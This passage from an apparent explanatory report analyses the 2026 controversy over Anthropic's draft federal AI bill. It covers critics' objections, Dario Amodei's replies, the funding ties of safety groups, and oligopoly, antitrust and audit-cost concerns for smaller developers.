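Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered Cimino point by point. He did not think the draft contained the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had named as its condition for preemption. He rejected the comparison with workplaces because a factory hazard is an ordinary danger whose harms and benefits a court can weigh, whereas losing control of an AI system might be permanent. The comparison also weakens Cimino's argument, since the workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without first warning the company.

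Mowshowitz's most practical objection was that a lobbyist who circulates a bill shows legislators what the company will accept, and later talks tend to start from there. Legislators who have seen a leading safety-minded lab propose self-certified evaluators will find it harder to insist on licensed ones, even if, as Cimino could reply, the offices had asked for the text.

### Amodei's replies

Dario Amodei joined the argument in late October, after Calvin published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. They included the draft bill, the company's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its removal of some commitments to slow down that had been in its safety policy. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei thanked Calvin for his investigative work and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He argued that the company's costly safety measures, such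 as strict biological safeguards and support for state laws, far outweighed the complaints.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in December, in a long post on X replying to an advocate of strict AI rules who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) contains a full translation. Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes by his team, which had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill and had written the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read the text because it was a quick response to requests from Congress, not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been one, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it.

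This is believable, and it helps answer the suspicion that he personally planned to weaken federal law. It doesn't help much with the wider problem, because congressional offices would have treated a draft from Anthropic as the company's position whether or not its chief executive had read it. Amodei also insisted that the company advocates the same things in every setting. In July, Anthropic had publicly asked for a government power to slow or block dangerous releases. The draft included such a power, but with conditions so strict that officials might seldom have been able to use it.

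Amodei defended the court procedure itself with an argument he admitted would look self-serving. He argued that an agency free to block models as it pleases may never develop a careful process and may approve too many, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This has some merit as an argument for making officials give reasons, but it does not support telling judges to ignore the officials' expertise. American courts regularly review decisions by environmental and drug regulators while giving weight to the regulators' technical findings, and those decisions usually remain in force during the case.

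### What he said about the earlier bills

Amodei also described Anthropic's part in SB 1047 and SB 53. He wrote that in 2024 he spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 and drafted several alternative versions himself. He had decided that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and he wrote that every large company loathed it. He also read the economics of regulation to test the charge of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense.

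He wrote that Anthropic had earlier produced a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large company would not oppose the bill. If this is accurate, Anthropic was involved in SB 53 well before endorsing it in September 2025 and may have supplied some of the text. The direction claim predicts this kind of drafting history, though here the lab apparently asked for more than the legislature passed.

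Amodei also claimed a key role in the Illinois audit law and said Anthropic had pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for bills stronger than SB 53. In October 2025, David Sacks had called Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation. That accusation did not fit the history of California's bills, but it fits 2026 better if Amodei's account is accurate. Amodei had a reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to convince a safety advocate that Anthropic had fought hard for strict laws.

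### Did the critics change Anthropic's position?

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that he also warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. In the December post he summarised what Anthropic would support:

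- risk assessments inside each company
- compulsory testing and audits
- embedded evaluators with access like that of employees
- waiting periods to slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI
- limits on pace that include blocking unsafe models.

He added that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. This reverses the October draft's position on the point its critics disliked most.

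The safety groups may have pushed Anthropic into this. If so, influence ran from the groups to the lab, contrary to the direction claim. But Amodei had published some of these ideas in September, before the leak, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which made stricter federal rules more realistic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a short conservative commentary, was unimpressed and described him as once more asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors.

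### Who pays the critics?

If the dependence claim were true, people whose funders own Anthropic shares would be expected to have criticised the draft gently or kept quiet. Transformer is the clearest test because it names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, and Coefficient's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Hashim called the draft's rigidity "indefensible" in a Transformer article whose headline described the bill as weak. A publication protecting those donors' investment would be unlikely to run that article.

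Two other critics have ties to the same circle of donors. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that its backers included Coefficient and current and former employees of frontier labs. Mowshowitz has helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Encode's and LawAI's links to Anthropic's shareholders are less well documented, so Calvin's and Bullock's criticism is weaker evidence on this point.

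Alex Bores joined the critics. The Public First network, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, had backed him heavily in the New York primary four months earlier.

The timing also counts in the critics' favour. Anthropic was about a month from selling shares to the public, so a group hoping for gifts from its employees had especially strong reason not to offend them. Encode's reaction suggests that it kept supporting the weakened SB 1047 in 2024 for practical reasons, not out of loyalty to Anthropic.

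One quarrel can establish only so much. The criticism threatened a draft bill and not Anthropic's revenue, so a donor with shares had little to lose from it. Many of those donors probably agreed with the critics, since they had funded AI safety for years before Anthropic existed. Nobody has checked whether the same critics were harsher about OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield. Still, several people with financial ties to Anthropic's shareholders attacked Anthropic by name over its main lobbying document, and there is no sign that any of them lost money for it.

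### The charge of oligopoly

Safety groups were asking Anthropic for stricter rules, but Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who backed Leading the Future, said the company already wanted too many. At a Reuters conference in Austin in September, he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026), he was mainly criticizing the money that people close to the two companies had given to groups campaigning for stricter rules.

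Lonsdale is also an Anthropic investor and told the same audience that he was proud of it. He would profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, so his warning is more credible than it would be from a competitor. However, his firm invests in many other technology companies, and the network he supported was fighting AI rules in elections. Blaming OpenAI for campaigns in favour of strict regulation is also odd, because its president had given millions to the other side.

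Open-source supporters shared the concern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that after Amodei's December post, some social media users asked whether Anthropic's plans would handicap open-source competitors.

A related dispute concerned antitrust law. In September Amodei had proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so labs that joined might need an exemption. Opponents of an exemption feared that it would turn the leading labs into a legal cartel.

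Their worry is reasonable. If four labs that each release a new model every three months agreed to wait six months instead, each would save on training and could keep charging for its current model for longer, while customers waited for something better. This would be profitable even if the labs had agreed to it purely for safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the delay was for testing or profit.

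But under a voluntary pact, a fifth company could ignore the limit and catch up while the other four waited, so the four would soon want the government to bind everyone. A compulsory limit would remove that threat, but it would also tend to preserve the ranking of companies on the day it began. Anthropic, which was often in first place in 2026, would have gained more from this than a lab trying to catch up.

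Labs could cooperate on safety without an exemption that broad. Sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour doesn't restrict anyone's output and raises much less of an antitrust problem. For agreements that do need protection, Congress could follow the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if the government sponsors and supervises their agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Government supervision would make it harder for labs to fix prices secretly, but slower development would still benefit whichever lab was ahead.

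### Stricter rules and smaller companies

Calvin and Lonsdale cannot both be right about who controls the safety groups. The groups denounced Anthropic's bill and demanded licensed evaluators and an easier way to block its models, which a lab that steered them would not have them do. Their demands are good evidence against the claim that labs direct safety groups, at least for Anthropic and these groups. But Lonsdale's worry about oligopoly is mainly about the effect of the rules, and even an independent group can ask for a rule that happens to favour large companies.

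For example, suppose each outside audit costs a developer $3 million. The table applies three 2026 audit schedules to two hypothetical companies, regardless of whether each law would cover them.

| Schedule | Annual cost | Share of $600 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year (Illinois law) | $3 million | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| Twice a year (June draft of the FRONTIER Act) | $6 million | 1% | 0.03% |
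| Every four months (Massachusetts bill) | $9 million | 1.5% | 0.045% |

The strictest schedule costs the smaller company an extra 1% of its revenue compared with the mildest, and costs the larger company only an extra 0.03%. A safety group that fights for three audits a year against the wishes of Google and OpenAI is not working for either, but the audits would still widen their advantage over the smaller company. Legislators can avoid this by setting a high coverage threshold. If only the four labs named in reports on the June draft had to pay for audits, the smaller company, with $600 million in revenue, would pay nothing.

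A threshold based on company size would not solve the problem for open models if the government could block any dangerous model. Cimino described the target as a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights cannot stop others from removing the safeguards, so its model would fit that description more easily than an Anthropic model with the same capabilities. The safety groups wanted the government to win such cases more often, which would have increased this disadvantage. Whether this disadvantage is a flaw depends on the model, since the lack of lasting safeguards is also a good reason to worry about publishing a dangerous one.

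Licensing evaluators could also restrict competition. Stigler's 1971 article used occupational licences as one of its main examples of rules that protect people already in a trade. If the government licensed only a handful of evaluators, they could raise their prices, and a new developer might wait months for an appointment while the established labs kept their regular slots. Bullock's objection to unlicensed evaluators would still apply, so Congress would have to weigh the risk of lax audits against that of having too few evaluators.
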